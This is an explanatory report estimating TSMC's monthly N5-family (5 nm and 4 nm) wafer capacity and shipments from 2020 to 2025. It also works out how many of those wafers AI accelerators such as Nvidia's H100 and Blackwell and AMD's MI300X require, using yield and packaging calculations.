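# TSMC's 5 nm and 4 nm wafer capacity and its use for AI accelerators, 2020–2025

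## What are N5, N4 and 4N, and what does "wafers per month" measure?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. Its 5 nm process entered volume production in 2020, and TSMC has since added improved versions, some of which it sells as 4 nm. Together they form the N5 family. AI accelerators are the data-centre chips that train and run AI models. Most of the leading ones from 2022 to 2025, including Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell and AMD's MI300, had compute chips made with the N5 family. Many phones and PCs also used chips from this family, so AI chips were not necessarily its main product. Finding out whether they were requires knowing how much the family produced.

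TSMC does not publish how many 5 nm or 4 nm wafers it can make in a month, so every figure is an outside estimate. Two estimates for the same factory can differ by a quarter or more without either being wrong, because "wafers per month" has several meanings.

### From wafer to accelerator

A wafer is a disc of silicon 300 mm (12 inches) across. A factory, or fab, builds transistors and wiring on it layer by layer, printing each layer's pattern with light that passes through a stencil called a mask. The finished wafer carries many copies of the same rectangular chip, which are called dies once they are cut apart.

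Yield is the share of dies that work. A single flaw can ruin a die, and large dies are more likely to have one, which matters for AI accelerators because their dies are very large. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's dataset on AI chip components, puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, falling as die area rises. One wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies.

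To become part of an accelerator, a working die needs fast memory close by. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC joins compute dies and HBM stacks on one base with a packaging process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Packaging also has a yield, which Epoch AI assumes is 95–99% for the mature form of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the newer form that Blackwell needs. When a package fails, the compute die inside it is wasted along with the memory, so packaging failures also use up N5-family wafers.

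After the fab finishes a wafer, testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. Epoch AI's model uses a lag of ten weeks between the finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator, with a range of eight to fourteen. Nvidia and AMD therefore sell most of their accelerators in the quarter after TSMC ships the wafers.

TSMC also assembles CoWoS packages on 12-inch wafers, and analysts quote its packaging capacity in wafers per month. These wafers carry whole packages, each with its compute dies and memory, so their number doesn't indicate how many N5-family wafers TSMC makes. A headline about TSMC's monthly wafers for AI may refer to either kind of wafer.

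### The variants

When TSMC presented N5 in August 2020, it said the process offered 15% more speed or 30% less power than its 7 nm process, with up to 80% more logic in the same area. The "5" does not correspond to any obvious dimension on the chip. WikiChip, an online chip reference, lists N5's pitch as 51 nm for the transistor gates and 28 nm for the wiring.

The later variants refine N5. N5P keeps N5's design rules, the geometric limits on a chip's layout, and the N4 variants are compatible with them, so a customer can carry a 5 nm design over without starting again. Frumusanu (2021) reported in *TSMC Manufacturing Update* that N4 is 6% denser than N5, which TSMC achieved through an optical shrink (printing parts of the logic slightly smaller), better versions of the standard building blocks and tighter design rules. N4 also needs fewer masks, though TSMC did not say which ones it had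 removed. Fewer masks should mean fewer passes through the printing machines, so the same equipment may be able to finish a few more N4 wafers than N5 wafers.

The table combines production years from TSMC's annual reports with the gains TSMC stated in 2020, in 2021 and on its technology page, *Optimized for Mobile and AI*.

| Process | Volume production | Change |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | Starting point of the family |
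| N5P | 2021 | 5% speed gain and 10% power improvement over N5 |
| N4 | 2022 | 6% denser than N5 through an optical shrink and tighter layout; fewer masks |
| N4P | 2023 | 11% faster than N5 |
| N4X | 2024 | 6% faster than N4P, at the cost of more leakage current |
| N4C | Trial production in the first half of 2025 | Denser components and a simpler, cheaper process than N4P |
| 4N | 2022 | Nvidia's version, for its Hopper accelerators |
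| 4NP | No year from TSMC | Nvidia's version, for data-centre Blackwell |

TSMC's documents give conflicting dates for the start of N4P volume production. Its 2024 annual report placed N4P in its third year of volume production, which implies a 2022 start. But in its 2022 report TSMC still expected production to begin in 2023, and its technology page and 2025 report are consistent with that, so 2023 is the better date. The family also has versions for particular markets, such as N5A for cars, which reached volume production in 2025.

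### Why 4N counts as 5 nm

N4 is a process that TSMC offers to any customer, while 4N is a version for Nvidia alone. TSMC's 2025 annual report does not include 4N or 4NP in its list of processes, and the sources that do mention 4N disagree about which process it is based on. WikiChip groups it with the 5 nm processes and puts N4, N4P, N4X and N4C under a separate 4 nm heading. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Boost 4nm & 5nm Output by 25%* (2022) includes 4N in the 5 nm-class family but also describes Hopper's process as a version of N4 for Nvidia. The disagreement does not affect wafer counts, since N5 and N4 belong to the same family.

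TSMC includes 4 nm chips in the revenue it reports for 5 nm. For the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC (2026) attributed 28% of its wafer revenue to 3 nm, 35% to 5 nm and 14% to 7 nm. These shares add up to the 77% it reported for 7 nm and everything more advanced, so 4 nm revenue must be included in one of them, and TSMC describes N4 as an enhanced version of its 5 nm technology. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* (2025) also counts N4 and N4P in the 5 nm figure, and with them Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 series. Epoch AI likewise prices the wafers for Blackwell's B200 and B300, which Nvidia markets as 4 nm, as N5-family wafers.

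It is also practical to treat the family as one pool, because TSMC presents capacity by family and customers can move between variants quickly. Frumusanu's report says that N6, the refined version of 7 nm, made up 15% of the 7 nm family's capacity at the end of 2020, and that TSMC expected its share to reach about half by the end of 2021. Frumusanu thought N4 might displace N5 in the same way. If it did, an estimate of "N5 capacity" that left out N4 and 4N would show a decline even though the fab was as busy as before.

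### Capacity, starts, shipments and utilisation

Installed capacity is the maximum number of wafers a month that the equipment in place could process. Wafer starts are the blank wafers that enter production in a month, and wafers shipped are the finished ones that leave for the customer. Utilisation is actual output divided by installed capacity.

Press reports blur capacity and wafer starts. In the 2022 article, Tom's Hardware relayed an estimate from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, that TSMC had capacity for up to 120,000 "wafer starts per month" on N5. This figure is the maximum number of wafers TSMC could have started each month, and a fab with few orders would start fewer.

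Wafer starts and shipments differ because a wafer spends months in the fab. In a steady fab the two are nearly equal, apart from scrapped wafers. In a growing fab, starts exceed shipments because the wafers shipped this month were started when the fab was smaller. Epoch AI counts wafers at shipment because it works back from TSMC's revenue, and TSMC reports the revenue shares on the basis of shipments. An estimate based on installed machines would measure capacity, so there is no reason to expect it to match Epoch AI's figure.

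The date of a capacity figure matters as much as its unit. For example, a fab might begin January with equipment for 60,000 wafers a month, add machines at an even pace to reach 100,000 by the end of December, and run at 90% utilisation all year.

- Its installed capacity at year-end is 100,000 wafers a month.
- Its average installed capacity over the year is 80,000 wafers a month.
- Its average output is 90% of that, or 72,000 wafers a month.

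Multiplying the December capacity of 100,000 wafers per month by twelve gives 1.2 million wafers for the year, 39% more than the 864,000 the fab made. The entire error comes from treating December's maximum as the monthly output for the whole year. If the monthly average of 72,000 counts wafers started, the average shipped is lower still, because some wafers started in the autumn don't ship until the new year.

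These gaps are wider when a fab grows faster, and the N5 family grew fast. In 2021, TSMC forecast that N5 family capacity would quadruple between 2020 and 2023. Epoch AI has the same problem with CoWoS because analysts publish year-end figures. It draws a straight line between these figures and adds up the months, which gives a usable average if TSMC installed the equipment at a fairly even pace.

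### What TSMC publishes

TSMC publishes wafer counts only for the company as a whole. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC gave a capacity of 17–18 million wafers for the year and shipments of 15.0 million. For 2024, the figures were 16–17 million and 12.9 million. Dividing shipments by capacity gives a rough utilisation of 76–81% in 2024 and 83–88% in 2025. TSMC does not state the rate itself. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), management attributed part of the rise in profit margin to higher utilisation but gave no percentage.

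These totals are of little help with the N5 family. They are in "12-inch equivalent" wafers, so they include the output of TSMC's older 8-inch and 6-inch fabs, converted by area (an 8-inch wafer counts as about 0.44 of a 12-inch one). The N5 lines could have run well above or below the company's average. TSMC also gives a narrower figure, a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers a year at its six largest 12-inch sites, but those sites run processes from 0.13 micrometres, a generation some two decades old, to 2 nm.

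TSMC publishes each process's share of wafer revenue every quarter. This is the most useful disclosure for estimating N5-family output, but shares of revenue differ from shares of wafers because newer wafers cost more. Epoch AI's median prices are $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm one, so at equal revenue TSMC would have shipped about 14% more 5 nm wafers. A process's share can also fall without its output falling, because total revenue may be growing. The 5 nm share went from 35% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 33% in TSMC's (2026) results for the second quarter of 2026. It was 28% in the third quarter, behind 3 nm at 33%, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026). TSMC's revenue in US dollars rose by 16% from the second quarter to the third, which would have offset most of the drop in share.

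By end market, TSMC attributed 58% of its 2025 revenue to high-performance computing (HPC), 29% to smartphones, 5% each to the internet of things and to cars, and the remaining 3% to consumer electronics and other uses. HPC includes chips for PCs, tablets, games consoles, ordinary servers and mobile-network base stations as well as AI chips, and TSMC does not split the category further in this breakdown.

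TSMC does not publish how much of its 5-nanometer revenue comes from HPC, phones, or any one customer. Its published shares, about 35% of revenue for 5-nanometer and 58% for HPC, allow HPC to account for anywhere from none to all of the 5-nanometer revenue. The two shares add up to less than 100%, so they need not overlap, and the HPC share is large enough to contain the whole 5-nanometer share. Narrowing that range requires knowing, from other sources, which chips use which process and how many of them the customers sold.

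TSMC also does not publish its capacity by process. It came close in June 2021. At its technology symposium, it told customers that it had shipped 500,000 N5 wafers to date and gave its N5 capacity for the coming years as multiples of the 2020 level, but it did not disclose that level.

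## How many N5-family wafers could TSMC make each month from 2020 to 2025?

TSMC probably had capacity for an average of about 40,000 N5-family wafers a month in 2020, and for about 120,000 by early 2022. In 2025 it shipped roughly 165,000–200,000 a month. The 2020 and 2022 figures are estimates of capacity and the 2025 figure is for shipments, so they are not directly comparable.

### The published estimates

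The estimates disagree most about the first year. DigiTimes put 5 nm capacity at 90,000 wafers a month in the fourth quarter of 2020, with plans for 105,000 in the first half of 2021 and 120,000 in the second. Tom's Hardware's *Analysts Forecast TSMC To Double 5nm Output This Year* reported that the brokerage China Renaissance Securities put capacity much lower, at 55,000–60,000 wafer starts a month in early 2021, and expected it to double to 110,000–120,000 a year later.

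By early 2022, DigiTimes was again reporting 120,000 wafers a month, the top of China Renaissance's forecast, along with an increase to 150,000. Tom's Hardware wrote that TSMC would install more equipment and reach 150,000 by the third quarter of 2022, while Zafar's *TSMC Boosts 5nm Production To 150,000 Wafers/Month Amidst Strong Demand* described the increase as already made. The Tom's Hardware version is more specific and more plausible, since a fab needs new machines to raise its capacity by a quarter. So 150,000 was a target for late 2022 and is probably too high as an average for the year.

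After 2022, the public estimates measure shipments rather than capacity. In a study of how far AI training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI estimated that TSMC shipped 130,000 wafers a month in the fourth quarter of 2023. Epoch AI's later dataset on chip components covers 2024 and 2025. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), available to subscribers, has more detailed capacity figures and models the growth of every 5 nm fab.

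| Period | Wafers per month | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q 2020 | 90,000 | DigiTimes | Capacity |
| Early 2021 | 55,000–60,000 | China Renaissance, via Tom's Hardware | Capacity |
| First half of 2021 | 105,000 | DigiTimes | Planned capacity |
| Second half of 2021 | 120,000 | DigiTimes | Planned capacity |
| Early 2022 | 110,000–120,000 | China Renaissance, via Tom's Hardware | Forecast capacity |
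| Early 2022 | 120,000 | DigiTimes, via Tom's Hardware | Capacity |
| 3Q 2022 | 150,000 | DigiTimes, via Tom's Hardware | Planned capacity |
| 4Q 2023 | 130,000 | Epoch AI | Shipments |
| 2024 average | 128,000 | Calculated from Epoch AI | Shipments |
| 2025 average | 181,000 | Calculated from Epoch AI | Shipments |

### Testing the early figures

TSMC's guidance gives a way to choose between DigiTimes and China Renaissance. In August 2020, TSMC expected its 5 nm production to double in 2021 and reach three times the 2020 level in 2022 (Cutress, 2020, *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*). By June 2021, its forecast was higher. Frumusanu reported that TSMC expected a fourfold increase between 2020 and 2023, starting with a doubling in 2021 and a further 75% increase in 2022, which gives 3.5 times the 2020 level in 2022.

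If capacity averaged 150,000 wafers a month in 2022, these multiples put the 2020 average at about 43,000 (150,000 ÷ 3.5) and the 2023 average at four times the 2020 level, or about 171,000. These are upper estimates, because 150,000 was more likely a target for late 2022. Using the 120,000 reported for early 2022 instead gives lower estimates of about 34,000 for 2020 and 137,000 for 2023.

| Year | Multiple of 2020 | If 2022 averaged 120,000 | If 2022 averaged 150,000 |
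|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 34,000 | 43,000 |
| 2021 | 2 | 69,000 | 86,000 |
| 2022 | 3.5 | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| 2023 | 4 | 137,000 | 171,000 |

China Renaissance's forecast fits this table. Capacity that climbed steadily from 57,500 to 115,000 wafers per month during 2021 would average about 86,000, the top of the table's range for that year. DigiTimes's two figures for 2021 average about 112,000, well above that range.

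The building plans also support the lower estimate. TSMC made its early 5 nm wafers at Fab 18 in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, which it built in phases, each with its own production lines. *TSMC Starts to Build Fab 18* (Shilov, 2018) reported that the three planned phases would together start more than a million wafers a year, or at least 83,000 a month. Two were to begin volume production in 2020 and the third in 2021. If the phases were the same size, two would start about 56,000 wafers a month, almost exactly China Renaissance's figure for early 2021. DigiTimes's 90,000 would fit all three phases running together, which was not due until later in 2021.

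TSMC had reportedly shipped 500,000 N5 wafers by June 2021, though reports of that month's symposium disagree on what it was counting. *TSMC unveils layout of Arizona fab* (Wang) gives the figure as more than 500,000 5 nm chips. "Chips" must be a mistake, because one wafer yields several hundred phone processors. At that rate, 500,000 chips would have taken only one or two thousand wafers, too few to supply the generation of iPhones that already used N5 chips.

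TSMC's actual total of 500,000 wafers is much closer to what it could have shipped under China Renaissance's capacity estimate than under DigiTimes's. By the end of May 2021, TSMC could have shipped about 460,000 wafers at China Renaissance's level and about 720,000 at DigiTimes's. These figures assume that capacity rose in three equal quarterly steps from the second quarter of 2020, when volume production began, to the level each source gives for the turn of the year, and that a wafer took three months to make.

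Both estimates could be right if DigiTimes counted idle equipment. In September 2020, trade restrictions forced TSMC to stop producing for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm and one of TSMC's first 5 nm customers, which left Apple as nearly the only customer for the process. If about 30% of its lines were idle, a fab with the capacity DigiTimes estimated would have shipped the 500,000 wafers. China Renaissance's figure is the better guide to how many wafers TSMC was making.

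### Estimating shipments from revenue

The estimates for late 2023 onwards are calculated by dividing revenue from N5-family wafers by the blended wafer price, which is the average across all customers and variants. The fourth quarter of 2025 is a worked example.

1. TSMC's total revenue was $33.7 billion. Part of that came from packaging, testing and making masks, and Epoch AI's figures imply that wafers brought in about $28.8 billion.
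2. TSMC attributed 35% of wafer revenue to 5 nm, which comes to $10.08 billion.
3. At $17,500 a wafer, that revenue represents 576,000 wafers.
4. Dividing by three gives 192,000 wafers a month.

Epoch AI did this for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. The last column converts its counts to monthly figures.

| Quarter | 5 nm wafer revenue | Wafers shipped | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Q 2024 | $6.07 billion | 347,000 | 116,000 |
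| 2Q 2024 | $6.48 billion | 370,000 | 123,000 |
| 3Q 2024 | $6.35 billion | 363,000 | 121,000 |
| 4Q 2024 | $7.92 billion | 453,000 | 151,000 |
| 1Q 2025 | $7.74 billion | 442,000 | 147,000 |
| 2Q 2025 | $9.33 billion | 533,000 | 178,000 |
| 3Q 2025 | $10.81 billion | 617,000 | 206,000 |
| 4Q 2025 | $10.08 billion | 576,000 | 192,000 |

The totals are about 1.53 million wafers in 2024 (128,000 a month) and 2.17 million in 2025 (181,000 a month). Epoch AI also publishes a higher series for 5 nm wafers worldwide, which it gets by assuming that TSMC has about 90% of the market. That series includes other manufacturers' wafers, so it overstates TSMC's output.

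The revenue figures in the calculation are fairly reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts TSMC's 2025 wafer revenue at $103.7 billion, and TSMC attributed 36% of that year's wafer revenue to 5 nm. This implies 5 nm revenue of $37.3 billion, within 2% of Epoch AI's total. TSMC rounds the shares to whole percentages, which can change a quarterly wafer count by about another 1.4%.

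The wafer price is much less certain, because TSMC negotiates it privately with each customer. Epoch AI gives a range of $16,000 to $19,000 for 5 nm. The 2025 average rises to about 198,000 wafers a month at $16,000 and falls to about 166,000 at $19,000.

Assuming a fixed wafer price may also overstate growth. Epoch AI's wafer counts rise by 41% from 2024 to 2025, the same as revenue, because the method attributes all revenue growth to extra wafers. If TSMC charged more per wafer in 2025, or sold more of the expensive variants, some of the revenue growth came from higher prices. Epoch AI's median price for a 4 nm wafer is $18,500. If the average price across variants had risen from $17,500 in 2024 to $18,500 in 2025, the 2025 estimate would average 171,000 wafers a month, 34% more than in 2024.

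Epoch AI's 3 nm counts suggest that the method runs a little high. They exceed those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, by 4–13% in each quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI says its fixed price may be a reason. Epoch AI's count for the fourth quarter equals 133,000 wafers a month. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, relayed a report from Taiwan that put 3 nm capacity at only 120,000–130,000 at the end of the year. If the 5 nm counts are too high by a similar percentage, the 2025 average would fall to 160,000–174,000.

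Epoch AI used two separate calculations to get 130,000 wafers a month for late 2023 and 116,000 for early 2024, so the difference is weak evidence that output fell.

### Were the lines full?

If TSMC kept to its 2021 guidance, it had capacity for 137,000–171,000 wafers a month in 2023. Epoch AI's figure of 130,000 wafers a month for the fourth quarter would then mean utilisation of 76–95%. The low end would fit a period of weak demand for phones and PCs, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that markets other than AI had bottomed out and recovered only mildly in 2025. But shipments alone can't show whether utilisation was that low, because TSMC may have responded to weak demand by installing equipment more slowly than planned, which would have left it with less capacity and fuller lines.

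TSMC's 5 nm lines appear to have been busy in 2025. Utilisation rose across the company, so some of that year's increase in 5 nm shipments probably came from equipment that had been underused in 2024.

According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC has also said that its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity is growing by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Nearly all of that capacity was 5 nm in 2022, since 3 nm production had barely begun. At that rate, 120,000–150,000 wafers a month in 2022 would grow to 234,000–293,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's counts for the two processes add up to 287,000 a month, which fits only if capacity in 2022 was close to 150,000 and the lines were almost full in 2025. If either condition fails, Epoch AI's prices are too low and its wafer counts too high.

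### Fab 18 and Arizona

TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in January 2018. A year later it began moving in more than 1,300 manufacturing tools, which took eight months. According to Cutress's article, 5 nm made up about 11% of the wafers TSMC expected to produce in 2020 on processes of 16 nm and below. The 5 nm share of revenue more than doubled in 2021.

By 2026 the site had grown beyond the original plan to eight phases, four for N5 and four for N3. Four N5 phases of the size planned in 2018 would provide at least 111,000 wafers a month, far below Epoch AI's figure of 181,000 for 2025. Reaching that figure would take about 40,000 from each phase, even with 20,000 from Arizona. The 2018 figure was a minimum, and TSMC says it has been getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. TSMC also uses its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines to support one another, so some N5 work may take place on equipment outside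 the four phases. Even so, an increase of more than 40% per phase is large, which is another reason to prefer the lower half of the 2025 range.

The other N5-family site is Fab 21 in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC announced it in May 2020 as a 5 nm fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, and aimed to start production in 2024. The fab began volume production on N4 in the fourth quarter of that year. At the planned size, it would account for about 11% of TSMC's N5-family shipments in 2025.

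The fab's current output is unclear. Tom's Hardware reports that first-phase capacity is growing 1.8-fold in 2026 but doesn't give wafer numbers. If the fab had already reached 20,000 wafers a month, that growth would take it to 36,000. If it was still building up to that level, it could be growing from 11,000 to 20,000.

### The conversion of N5 lines to N3

In 2026 TSMC has been converting part of its 5 nm capacity to 3 nm. In January, it said it would convert N5 capacity wherever necessary. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was continuing to convert 5 nm tools in Tainan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October that the conversion was still under way.

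The reason is a shortage of 3 nm wafers, which Wei attributed mainly to AI and other high-performance computing. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put 3 nm capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, still too little to meet orders. New fabs will take longer to add capacity. One 3 nm fab in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028, with a fab in Arizona starting between them.

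Conversion is quicker because the two processes share most of their equipment. Tom's Hardware says N3 reuses 85–90% of the tools for N5, and Fab 18 already has lines for both. Saleem's *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines* cites a Taiwanese publication that puts the overlap at 80–90% and the conversion time at 6–12 months. A line that TSMC began converting in January 2026 might therefore produce nothing until the summer or even the end of the year.

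Saleem also reports that weaker demand for cheaper phones had left some 4 nm lines idle. MediaTek and Qualcomm, which design phone processors, had cut their 4 nm production by 20,000–30,000 wafers, enough for 15–20 million chips. The article does not give the period, so the cut can't be subtracted from a monthly capacity figure.

TSMC has not said how many N5 wafers a month it is giving up, but the growth in 3 nm capacity gives a rough upper limit. The report that 정 relayed puts 3 nm capacity at 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 180,000 at the end of 2026. No new 3 nm fab opens between those dates, so the extra 50,000–60,000 must come from converted N5 lines, more tools in existing buildings and higher productivity. If a converted line makes as many N3 wafers as it made N5 wafers, TSMC would lose at most 50,000–60,000 N5 wafers a month, or about 30% of its 2025 N5 shipments.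 The loss could be larger if N3 wafers need more time on each machine.

Revenue does not yet show a loss on that scale. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reported total revenue of $46.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with 5 nm at 28% of wafer revenue. If wafers still made up 84% of total revenue, 5 nm revenue was about $11 billion, some 9% more than in the fourth quarter of 2025. Higher prices could explain that rise even if TSMC shipped fewer wafers.

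## Which AI accelerators use the N5 family, and how many wafers do they need?

One N5-family wafer provides about 43 H100s, or 15–22 of the Blackwell GPUs that followed. A million H100s therefore need about 23,000 wafers, and a million Blackwells need 46,000–65,000. A year's accelerator sales understate the wafers used that year, because TSMC makes the wafers months earlier and designers build up stock. In 2025, export controls also held up the sale of more than a million accelerators that Nvidia had already built.

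### The chips and their processes

| Accelerator | Designer | Process for compute dies | Compute dies | Area of each die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 4N | 1 | 814 mm² |
| H20 | Nvidia | 4N | 1 | 814 mm², if it uses the H100's die |
| B200, B300 | Nvidia | 4NP | 2 | About 800 mm² |
| MI300X | AMD | N5 | 8 | About 115 mm² |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5 nm | No firm figure | No firm figure |
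| Trainium2 | Amazon | 5 nm | No firm figure | No firm figure |

Nvidia's white paper gives the H100's process and die area. A later Nvidia comparison puts the H200 in the same Hopper generation, with one 4N die and more memory than the H100. The evidence for the H20, a Hopper chip for the Chinese market, is weaker. Lockwood's reference page on the H100 includes the H20, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two share a die.

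Nvidia gives the process and the number of dies for Blackwell, and describes each die as "reticle-sized". The reticle limit is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, put it at 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 uses about 800 mm² per die. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of a chip taken from a server, also found two dies close to the limit.

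AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies stacked on four 6 nm dies that hold cache and connections, as described in TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*. TSMC makes the compute dies on its 5 nm process, according to AMD's white paper, and only these dies use N5-family wafers. Their combined area is about 920 mm², by outside estimates.

The information on which processes Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 use comes from Epoch AI, not from the two companies. Epoch AI also estimates many die sizes from analyst and press reports, so a wafer count for either chip would be less certain than one for the H100.

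### Dies per wafer and yield

Rectangles don't fill a circle, so every wafer loses some area at its edge. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

candidate dies ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the H100, a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die give 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, as Epoch AI assumes, the number falls to 60.

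Some of these candidate dies will have flaws. If flaws land at random, the share of dies with none is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of flaws per unit of area. At an assumed 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, 44% of H100-sized dies would be flawless.

Nvidia can sell many of the dies that have flaws. The full die has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that do the calculations, but the main version of the H100 uses only 132 of them and the lower-power PCIe version uses 114. The H100 uses 50 of the die's 60 MB of level 2 cache and ten of its twelve memory controllers. A die with a flaw in one of the unused parts can still become an H100, so the yield should be well above 44%. At a 70% yield, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for advanced processes, a wafer gives about 44 usable dies.

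A 70% yield may be a little high for one of the largest dies TSMC can print. For the B200's dies, which are nearly the same size and made on the same process family, Epoch AI uses a range of 40–70% centred on 60%. At 60%, an H100 wafer would give 38 good dies.

To get from accelerators to wafers, Epoch AI also allows for dies lost in packaging:

wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

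For an accelerator with several compute dies, "dies per wafer" means the number of complete sets of dies per wafer. The table applies the formula to three accelerators, with two sets of assumptions for the B200. The 97% packaging yield is the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for the mature form of CoWoS. The 80% yield is the midpoint of its 65–95% range for the newer form used in the B200.

| | H100 | B200, at the H100's yields | B200, at Epoch AI's yields | MI300X |
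|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies per wafer | 63 | 64 | 64 | 552 |
| Complete sets per wafer | 63 | 32 | 32 | 69 |
| Die yield | 70% | 70% | 60% | 89% |
| Packaging yield | 97% | 97% | 80% | 97% |
| Accelerators per wafer | 43 | 22 | 15 | 60 |
| Wafers per million accelerators | 23,000 | 46,000 | 65,000 | 17,000 |

A B200 needs about twice the wafer area of an H100 because it has two dies, each almost as large as the H100's single die. Blackwell also has higher packaging losses, which increase the number of wafers needed and were probably greatest early on. Epoch AI says a mask change had fixed the initial yield problem by late 2024 and that yields improved further during 2025. With 90% packaging yield and 60% die yield, a million B200s would take about 58,000 wafers.

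The MI300X needs fewer wafers than the H100, even though it contains about 13% more N5 silicon, because its dies are smaller. Small dies leave less unused space at the edge of the wafer, so one wafer holds 552 of them, enough for 69 sets of eight before accounting for defects. Each defect also ruins only 115 mm² of silicon instead of 814 mm². At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 89% of the small dies would have no defects.

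AMD can also use some of the remaining 11%. Club386's *AMD Instinct MI300 architecture examined* reports that AMD activates 38 of the 40 compute units on each die, and suggests yield and cost as the reasons. The saving in N5 wafers comes with a more complicated package, though, and the base dies need 6 nm wafers.

### Epoch AI's 2024 calculation

In its 2024 study of AI training, Epoch AI estimated that 2 million H100s would use about 5% of a year's 5 nm capacity. H100 shipments for 2024 were then expected to be 1.5–2 million. Epoch AI divided 2 million by 28 dies per wafer to get 71,429 wafers, which is 4.6% of a year's output at 130,000 wafers a month.

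At 44 good dies per wafer, the same 2 million GPUs need about 45,000 wafers, or 2.9% of the year's output. A 60% yield raises this to 53,000 wafers, or 3.4%. Packaging losses of 3% would add fewer than 2,000 wafers in either case.

The difference depends on what the figure of 28 refers to. Epoch AI describes it as the number of H100 dies per wafer "after accounting for defects", so it meant good dies. However, about 28 H100 packages also fit on a CoWoS wafer, and Epoch AI first gives the figure in a note to a sentence about CoWoS capacity. An H100 package holds the GPU die and six memory positions of about 11 × 11 mm each. Together these cover 1,540 mm², and the formula for candidate dies gives 27–29 packages of that size per wafer.

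Epoch AI's figure of 28 per wafer could come from packaging or from die yield, since 44% of 63 candidate dies is also 28. Either way, it is too low for estimating N5-family wafer use. A count of flawless dies leaves out those that Nvidia sells with parts switched off. If the figure came from packaging, then 71,429 is the number of CoWoS wafers that 2 million H100s need, and they need far fewer N5-family wafers.

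Correcting the figure of 28 lowers the H100 estimate, but the H100 was only part of AI demand in 2024. In Epoch AI's later dataset, Nvidia sold roughly 680,000 H200s and 350,000 H20s in the fourth quarter. Those sales required about 24,000 wafers, more than half the corrected estimate for a full year of H100s.

### Wafers that sales figures miss

Accelerators are sold ten weeks after their wafers are finished, so Epoch AI assigns ten-thirteenths of the wafers used for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter and the rest to the quarter of sale. The lag makes little difference when sales are flat, but when sales are growing, TSMC makes more wafers in a quarter than that quarter's accelerator sales require.

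Amazon's Trainium2 is a good example because its volume grew steadily. Epoch AI estimates 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 units for the four quarters of 2025, or 1.09 million for the year, and projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. Under Epoch AI's split, which uses a ten-week lag, TSMC finished enough wafers in 2025 for 1.22 million units, 13% more than that year's volume. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the lag as 12 weeks, which would widen the gap to 15%.

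Some wafers wait much longer to be packaged. In July 2023, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had ordered a large number of H100 wafers well before it could package them. TSMC processed these wafers almost to completion and stored them in a die bank. The arrangement kept TSMC's underused lines busy and got Nvidia a somewhat better price.

TSMC counts revenue only when it completes a wafer, so banked wafers don't appear in revenue-based estimates of output or in Nvidia's sales until later, after they have taken up time on the machines.

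Unsold stock is another source of error. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of it to data-centre GPUs. About $3.8 billion was raw materials, which Epoch AI takes to be largely memory, and these used no N5-family wafers. The remaining $17.6 billion was split evenly between finished products and chips still in production. TSMC had already made the compute dies for both groups, so applying Epoch AI's percentages to them gives $12–14 billion of GPUs that used wafers but did not appear in sales. Epoch AI notes that counting all the unfinished chips towards 2025 may slightly overstate that year's wafer use, because Nvidia took its inventory almost four weeks into 2026.

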